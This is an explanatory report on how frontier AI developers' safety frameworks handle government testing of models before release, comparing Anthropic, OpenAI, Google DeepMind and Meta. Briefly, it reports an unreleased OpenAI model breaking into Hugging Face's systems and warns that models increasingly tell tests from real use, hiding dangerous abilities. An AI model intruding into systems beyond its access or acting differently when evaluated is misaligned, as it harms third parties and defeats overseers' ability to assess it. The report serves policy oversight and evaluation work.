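# Government access to frontier AI models before release: what developers' safety frameworks promise and whether the promises are kept

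## What are safety frameworks, and who tests models for governments?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its day. General-purpose means that a single model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code and answering scientific questions. Sixteen companies defined frontier models roughly this way in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Developers of frontier models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

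Useful abilities of this kind are hard to separate from dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which most of those companies belong, gives the example of skill in biological research, which can speed up drug discovery but also make a biological weapon easier to build. Since 2023, governments have therefore sought pre-deployment access, the chance to test a model before the developer releases it to customers or the public.

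Whether a government gets to test a model before release depends on the developer's published safety framework, any separate agreement between the two, and any law that applies. These documents cannot show what the developer did when a particular model was ready.

### How a framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, which safeguards those capabilities require, and who decides on release. METR, a non-profit that tests models for developers, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI published early examples the same year. By December 2025, twelve developers had a framework, according to that month's version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

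The mechanism starts with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The developer then tests whether the model has reached that level. Evaluators have to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test will make a dangerous model look safe. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft, and others limit what users can get out of the model. Finally, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. Its appeal is that a company can decide how to respond to a danger before the danger exists.

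For example, under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quoted in December 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools of 2021, it gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological or chemical threat. Suppose OpenAI tests a new model and finds that people with basic training succeed with its help at a key stage where they fail with the older tools. The model is then High, and OpenAI must not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its engineers might block certain requests and then try to get round the block. If they keep succeeding, OpenAI can't release the model.

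Comparing models with a fixed 2021 baseline keeps the threshold in the same place from year to year. The alternative is to measure how much danger a model adds to what other companies' models already make possible, in which case the same test result might not cross the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this second approach can lead to "risk creep", in which each developer takes a small step beyond the last. It also says that fixed baselines could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

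In the example, OpenAI sets the threshold, runs the tests, judges the safeguards and makes the decision. The if-then structure doesn't require anyone outside the company to take part. METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve frameworks, but this category includes internal boards as well as outside reviewers, so a framework can qualify without mentioning a government. The frameworks share a vocabulary but don't all contain the same elements. Nine of the twelve had capability thresholds (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not), and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the passage on thresholds that METR quotes lets developers define the thresholds themselves.

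### Who does the testing

Most of the bodies that test models before release are not regulators. The British government launched the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that summit, set the institute a first milestone of having an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models. The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it relies on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation would change that.

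Its American counterpart, which has had three names, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST (2024) traces to President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump repealed the order but kept the institute. In June 2025 his Commerce Secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its job as more or less the same. In autumn 2026, after Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its agreements with developers from before that change carry the name CAISI.

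None of the renamings gave the centre power to compel developers to cooperate. The centre currently describes its agreements and standards as voluntary in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework for early government access to models but expressly withheld authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Later that month, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A separate bill, introduced in November, would make reviews compulsory and assign them to the National Security Agency.

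An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compares CAISI's testing with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. CAISI does not prescribe standards, and it can test a model only if the developer gives it access.

The EU AI Office is the regulator within the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, so it can legally enforce its requests.

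Third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test models before release. They work for the developer, on terms the developer accepts. A company that promises "external testing" may mean only these evaluators, and can keep that promise without giving any government access to the model.

### Notification, consultation and access

A government can be involved at three levels. With notification, the developer tells the government about a model or a test result but does not let it test the model. With consultation, the developer asks the government for advice, such as where to set a threshold or how to test a model's knowledge of nerve agents, but does not have to follow it. With access, the government's own testers run the model and reach their own results.

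A government that is only notified has to trust the developer's findings. In a consultation, officials can contribute knowledge that companies lack, some of it classified, but they still rely on the company's account of how its model performed. With access, government testers can check the model themselves, as far as their time and equipment allow. Unless a law or an agreement prevents it, the developer can still release the model regardless of what they find. Phrases such as "work with governments" or "share information" can describe more than one of these arrangements, so readers have to check each text closely to see which one a company could be held to.

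### Why release is an awkward line

Pre-deployment access means access before a model is released, but by the time of release the developer's own staff may have been using the model for some time, a practice known as internal deployment. Some of the dangers that frameworks name can arise during this period. METR lists automated AI research among the three most common concerns in the frameworks, and a model can speed up AI research inside the company that built it even if no one else ever uses it. Thieves can also steal the weights of an unreleased model.

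Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI must have security controls during development for models that reach the "High" threshold, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before deployment. At the next threshold, "Critical", it must also reduce the risk during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". A government test in the weeks before launch suits a High model well enough, but for a Critical model it could come after much of the exposure to the risk it was meant to assess.

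Release also happens in stages, from staff to selected partners to the public, so the timing of government access depends on which stage counts as release. The June 2026 order envisages government access for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. This is earlier than a public launch but may be well after staff have begun using the model. Testing by agreement can happen earlier. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not name those models or say whether the developers were already using them in-house.

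A model changes during training, so the version that testers examine early may differ from the one that customers get. Tests close to release may also miss problems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before deployment.

### What the first pledges say

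The Biden White House published the first set of pledges, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, in July 2023. Leading developers committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for dangers that include biological weapons and cyberattacks. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The external testers would be "independent domain experts", whom each company could choose itself. Under a separate heading on information sharing, the companies pledged that they "will engage closely with governments", civil society and academia, "as appropriate". A company could meet that pledge by notifying or consulting governments, because no clause commits it to giving them access to the model.

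The scope was also narrow. Where the July commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than the industry frontier of the time, which the text illustrates with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They therefore did not call for red-teaming a model that only matched GPT-4. For the second round, in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compared each new model with the same company's previous best, so models from a firm well behind the leaders could be covered. It also added that red-teamers were to look at the listed dangers "where relevant to the model’s capabilities and use case", and that information sharing had to be consistent with a company's contractual obligations.

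The Bletchley statement of November 2023 was the first of these texts to give governments a role in testing. In it, governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models "developed within their countries", both before and after deployment. This wording requires little of governments, since they can leave the evaluations to someone else. Because most of the developers at the summit were American, the statement gives the US government the leading role for their models, and Britain's part depends on collaboration between governments "as appropriate". The companies recognised the importance of collaborating on tests and acknowledged a responsibility to conduct their own.

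Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, described the result in stronger terms, saying that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework". Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), which quoted him, also noted that the agreement was non-binding. Six months later, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to pre-deployment testing, and cited a Politico report that three had yet to do so. The published Bletchley statement contains no such commitment by any company, so it cannot be used to check the terms of any commitment the four made elsewhere.

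Companies promised more in the Seoul Commitments of May 2024. Each of the sixteen signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and four more companies joined later. The wording is firmest on the companies' own restraint and looser on the role of governments. In the extreme case, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds.

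Commitment I says that risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", and names home governments among the possible evaluators. This is the closest the text comes to government access, but it only covers considering any results that exist and does not oblige a company to let a government produce them. Under Commitment II, companies should define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments, "as appropriate". Under Commitment VII, they should give trusted actors, including home governments, the details that they cannot make public, again "as appropriate". The text does not say who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the company decides.

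The commitments define "home government" as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, that is the United States. Britain announced the commitments jointly with South Korea and already had a testing institute, UK AISI. For these companies, however, the commitments cover UK AISI only through a reference in Commitment I to other bodies that a home government might "deem appropriate".

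The phrase also applies to timing. Companies are to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Belfield's 2025 paper on that second part, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, has as its title a question the commitments leave open. The commitments cover the period before release, when a model may be in use only inside the company, but they don't specify what a government should learn then, or when.

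Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but said regulation would have to accompany them. The eight commitments require little outside scrutiny. Commitment VIII asks a company to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models and its framework, so a company could comply by publishing a framework that says no government takes part.

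## What do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks since the Seoul summit of May 2024. As of early December 2026, the latest published versions appear to be version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026; version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025; and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026. None of these versions promises to let a government test a model before release. Google DeepMind aims to notify governments in one narrow case. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to work with outsiders under conditions that they mostly judge for themselves, and each once made governments a promise that its current framework omits.

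### Anthropic: outside review of the company's reasoning

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous it thinks its models are and what it is doing about the danger. The company's own experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and decide on the development and deployment plans that depend on it.

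Outsiders take part mainly by reviewing these reports. Anthropic "will work toward a practice" of public external review but does not promise one for every report. It must arrange a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not judge whether the conclusions were right. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request a review at other times.

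A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. It does so if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers normally gain a factor of 3 in a year from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better algorithms, for a combined factor of 9. Two years of such progress in one year would be a factor of 81. The threshold is a very high bar for compulsory outside review, and a model could give substantial help with biological weapons without reaching it.

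Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026 so that it is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, keeping the overall pace steady. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady pace might just continue. But under the revised threshold, a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without triggering the only review the policy requires.

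Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (November 2026), an AI-written article based on a Financial Times story, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. This second-hand summary is weak evidence that the part was the automated-research threshold, but if it was, any significantly redacted Risk Report on the model would now need an outside review.

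The review also comes late, normally after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic "will try to work toward" completing the outside review before the board completes its own.

Risk Reports aren't timed to model releases either. Suppose Anthropic publishes one in February and releases a much more capable model in March. It must publish an analysis of the new model's risks at that point, but the rule on outside review applies only to Risk Reports, and the next one could appear as late as August. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait for a reviewer's verdict before releasing a model. Reviewers may criticise the company freely as long as they protect confidential information.

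Reviewers see almost the whole report, including most of what Anthropic removes from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on part of the February 2026 report, lists some of the material METR had: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This material allowed METR to check Anthropic's argument in some depth. The policy does not promise reviewers access to the model, however, and on testing it says only that Risk Reports will cover evaluations by external parties "as appropriate".

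The promises barely mention governments. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic "will" identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, recommend ways to detect and respond to them, and share this with policymakers. Officials would learn about the threat, but the clause does not oblige Anthropic to tell them which model prompted the work or how that model performed.

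Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective from May 2025, went further on this point. Under it, the company "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs stronger protections than its ASL-2 baseline. The trigger was clear, and Anthropic reached it that same month, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The clause, which has no equivalent in version 3.4, required only notification and gave the government no say over the release.

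Anthropic's promise about private reviewers has grown. Version 2.2 committed the company to seek input from outside experts, whereas the current version describes reviewers who see nearly everything and publish their conclusions. An April 2026 update gave the trust the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic also kept its commitment to hire a third party, roughly once a year, to check whether it has followed its own procedures. Such checks can find real but small lapses. Anthropic (2026) reports in its version history that its own review of the policy's first year found one set of evaluations finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

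Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0, the February rewrite, as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy itself gives competition as a more specific reason. If one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument about pausing doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the notice to government, since telling an official about a model takes a company almost no time. One speculative explanation is that Anthropic may have considered the clause redundant, because it now deals with legal duties in separate documents and has a testing agreement with CAISI. In the changelog, Anthropic calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and lists no individual changes.

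### OpenAI: third parties, if OpenAI sees a need

The outside testing in OpenAI's framework is closer to what a government tester would want, because it involves the model itself. If OpenAI thinks a deployment needs deeper testing for dangerous capabilities, it "will work with" third parties to evaluate the model, "when available and feasible". Under a similar clause, OpenAI "may" have third parties try to break the model's safeguards, particularly for models above its High threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews the evidence on each model, may also ask independent experts for an opinion.

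These clauses concern access before release, but OpenAI decides whether they apply, so a model that crosses the High threshold does not automatically go to an outside tester. The clauses do not mention governments, so a contractor hired by OpenAI would satisfy them.

Outside testers can delay an OpenAI release only by persuading people inside the company. Their findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. A government tester might find a way around the safeguards that OpenAI's engineers missed. If OpenAI has rated the model's capability High, that finding should count for a lot, but OpenAI judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the tester has no formal way to object.

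In the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". It did not specify which governments would get access, how early, or for how long, so it would have been hard to hold OpenAI to the promise, even through reputational pressure. The same document provided for independent third parties to audit OpenAI's evaluations at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group or at the request of the company's leaders or board. Version 2 replaced both commitments with the conditional clauses on third parties, which promise outsiders less.

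In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the new version focuses more sharply on the risks that matter most, sets stronger requirements for reducing them, and gives clearer guidance on how the company evaluates and discloses them. These reasons explain why the document was reorganised but not why government access was lost.

Critics focused on how much the new text bound the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time, found version 2 more sensibly organised and much better on the risks of models used inside the company, but complained that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". If a framework doesn't specify how hard a safeguard should be to get past, an outside tester who gets past it in two days can't show that the model has failed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework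 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had narrowed the framework's scope by removing persuasion from the list of dangers it tracks.

In August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the framework largely dated from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. The rewrite had become urgent because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because OpenAI could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI said the rewrite was part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to the breach.

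OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December, but it has published other documents alongside the old one. The earliest, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), dates from May 2026, before the August announcement. It explains how OpenAI's practices fit Californian and European rules, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, says that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it goes to outsiders. The first review helps to close version 2's gap on internal deployment. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's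 safety committee, both of which are part of OpenAI.

OpenAI has also made a promise about a single model, Astra. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before deploying it. On government access, this was firmer than anything in OpenAI's framework, because it named government agencies, put the evaluation before release and left out the words "when available and feasible". However, it covered only cyber capabilities, and OpenAI did not promise to wait for the agencies' agreement.

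### Google DeepMind: notification if a risk is out of hand

Google DeepMind's framework has the most explicit clause on governments. The company calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. If a model reaches one and the company assesses that the model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to overall public safety, it "aim[s] to share" relevant information with the appropriate government authorities. That information may include test results and plans for reducing the risk. The wording dates from earlier versions of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, including version 3.0, from September 2025. ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company policies, still lists a "qualified commitment" of this kind.

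iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* made the commitment sound firmer than it is, reporting that Google "will share" information with governments in these circumstances. Google says only that it aims to share the information, so it could fail to do so without breaking its word.

The word "unmitigated" limits the clause even more than the verb does. Suppose a new model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind adds safeguards, concludes that they work, and releases the model. By the company's own assessment, the risk is no longer unmitigated, so the clause doesn't require it to tell any government about the model. The clause would apply only if the company judged that its safeguards had failed or did not yet exist. But a government would also want to test the model in the ordinary case, where the company believes its safeguards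 work, because the company may be wrong.

The clause promises only notification. It sets no deadline, does not tie notification to a model's release, and gives officials no power to delay deployment. In version 3.0, Google's own governance bodies decide on release after reviewing a safety case.

The commitment to other outsiders is looser still. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind "may use" external evaluators when it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a critical level. *The Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's summary of the current framework, commits the company to involving external parties "where required or appropriate". "Required" presumably means required by law, and Google judges what else is appropriate.

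Google DeepMind's promise about governments expanded early and has changed little since. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, the company said only that it intended to explore policies for alerting outside bodies when a model met certain thresholds. In the second, from February 2025, it added an aim to share information. In the announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the choice of thresholds and safeguards would need input from broader society, "including governments", but it set up no procedure for getting that input. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described the third version as an evidence-based response to emerging risks that drew on work with outside experts.

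Version 3.1 changed other parts of the framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, says the update raised the standard of security against theft and misuse and added a new set of capability levels for the company to track. The update also added a section on governance, which the analysis calls "thin". It concludes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside. The clause on governments supports that view, since the company's own assessment determines whether the clause applies.

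### The retreat from promises to stop

An outside test is more useful if the developer has promised to stop when the result is bad. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all make at least some of their promised restraint depend on what their competitors do.

The change is clearest at Anthropic. Up to version 2.2 of its policy, it committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

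The policy now says that Anthropic "will delay" development and deployment in only a few cases. In one, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but only for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. In another, it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, and it would delay until it could match them. Neither case covers a close competitor with poor safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. For that situation, the policy instead provides an internal check, requiring both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its own risks with those of others.

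OpenAI made a similar move ten months earlier. Under version 2, it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked the clause to growing competitive pressure. Google DeepMind says more generally that its security recommendations work only if the whole industry adopts them.

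Critics had complained about Anthropic's shifting commitments before the rewrite. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy to define the ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4 in the form it had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete responded that the original promise had also covered detailed warning signs, and that the main version history did not flag the change, although a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

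Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, made a broader criticism in autumn 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin listed the loss of Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop among several signs that the company had drifted from its principles. He also objected that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by citing, among other things, the company's support for California's SB 53, its strict filtering of biological content, and its delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepted that these were considerable sacrifices. They are evidence about the company's character, but they don't address Calvin's point about what it is bound to do.

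Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently paused work without a pledge that forced them to. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next generation of models, usually the first stage of building one, by at least six weeks, to January. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, Amodei said that the delay was a precaution, that no incident or specific concern had prompted it, and that the company might extend it. OpenAI has paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy had clarified that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. It is also free to resume, and if a government found a serious danger in a model, no clause in the policy would require Anthropic to wait.

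### The pledge to embed outside evaluators

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to advance their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators inside the company, the largest recent promise to outsiders. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match the commitment.

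Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) distinguishes external evaluators, who typically receive a model or a report for a limited time, from embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it, talk to the staff involved, check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. Because this access covers training and internal deployment, its timing is much better than anything in the three frameworks.

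Anthropic's first partner was the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that it is awkward for a company to pay its own examiner while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

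On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. The team works apart from other METR staff, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

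Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only within narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms make METR more independent, and Anthropic seems to have arrived at them through negotiation. Reuters reported, in an article carried by CNA, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

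The other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights and adds the employee-like access.

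SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, a full external review must leave reviewers free to publish anything that isn't confidential, so a review that needs Anthropic's approval for publication would not qualify. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

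Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about how much six people could achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it "the best news I’ve seen all week". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that banks get whole teams of examiners using methods developed over decades, whereas six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot and judge it by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve.

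The bank comparison is also weak because bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas METR is a private body that Anthropic chose and let in. Anthropic remains responsible for its models and for deciding whether to release them. The pledge gives government officials no access of their own, though they can read what METR publishes. It is also not part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose latest version predates it by two months, so the policy's rule that the board must approve any change does not apply to the pledge.

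OpenAI's side of the pledge is harder to assess because CNA's account describes who Anthropic's evaluators are and what they may see, but gives no such terms for OpenAI. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed terms for all developers, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Outsiders could use those terms to compare the two companies' arrangements once OpenAI publishes its own.

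## What do the other developers promise?

Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA also publish frameworks, as do a few smaller companies. Neither Meta nor xAI promises to let a government test a model before release. Microsoft says it uses outside evaluators, but its own staff decide when to involve them, and none has to come from a government. In June 2026, four other large developers, three Chinese and one French, still had no full framework. All four publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot take back after release.

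### Meta: officials help to define the danger

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaced a framework from February 2025. Meta begins with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as people with little training obtaining a known chemical weapon. It then works out how a model could help bring about each one, which it calls threat modelling. At this stage, Meta holds workshops with outside experts "where relevant". A footnote adds that for certain types of catastrophic risk "this will necessarily include working with government officials", because they have knowledge needed for a proper assessment.

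"Necessarily" is a strong word by the standards of these documents, but the footnote is about consultation. Officials help Meta decide what to look for, and Meta then looks for it. The footnote doesn't specify which governments or risks it covers.

Meta is more precise about what triggers testing. It carries out red-teaming for cyber, chemical and biological risks once a model reaches certain performance levels in the relevant skills, "involving external experts when appropriate". For cybersecurity, Meta gives the model simple hacking exercises and allows ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the exercises in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and delays the planned deployment until it has run harder tests. Reaching 75% doesn't trigger testing by anyone outside Meta.

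Meta also gives some illustrative pass marks for safeguards. One uses BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone to develop biological weapons. A model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting round safeguards. The second mark is low, since a model could give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions and still pass, though Meta wants further evidence before it releases a model rated high. But an outside tester could use these marks to show that a model has failed, and critics said OpenAI's framework gave outsiders no way to do that.

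Meta's Chief AI Officer, or the Director of Alignment and Risk who works under that officer, decides whether to release a model. Either can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. No clause in Meta's framework makes approval depend on what an outsider finds.

One of Meta's promises to governments covers the period before release. The company will regularly assess the catastrophic risks of models that its own staff use and, "as appropriate, provide relevant authorities with a summary". It will send faster updates if it sees dangerous capabilities rising unprecedentedly fast. Meta promises only to notify authorities, and it judges what is appropriate. The promise is still broader than Google DeepMind's clause, which applies only when the company believes that a serious risk is unmitigated.

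Meta also publishes a preparedness report, its name for a system card, with each release. Meta says these reports will describe the "access given to internal and external evaluators", so readers should be able to learn how much of the model outside testers could examine, though only around the time of release.

In the first version of its framework, Meta's response to a model at the "critical" level was "Stop", and its response at the "high" level was "Do not release". The responses are now "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report in which outside experts grade AI companies, lists Meta among the developers that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describes the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous".

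Both descriptions have some support. The old promise to stop, in the passage that METR quoted in December 2025, already applied only if Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta has also lowered the bar for rating a model dangerous. Its main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning that the model was essential to it. Now it is enough for the model to "substantially contribute" as a material factor. The new framework should therefore rate more models as dangerous, but it gives Meta more freedom to continue with them.

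### xAI: fewer outsiders than before

Elon Musk's company xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The company's current framework, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and uses the old name.

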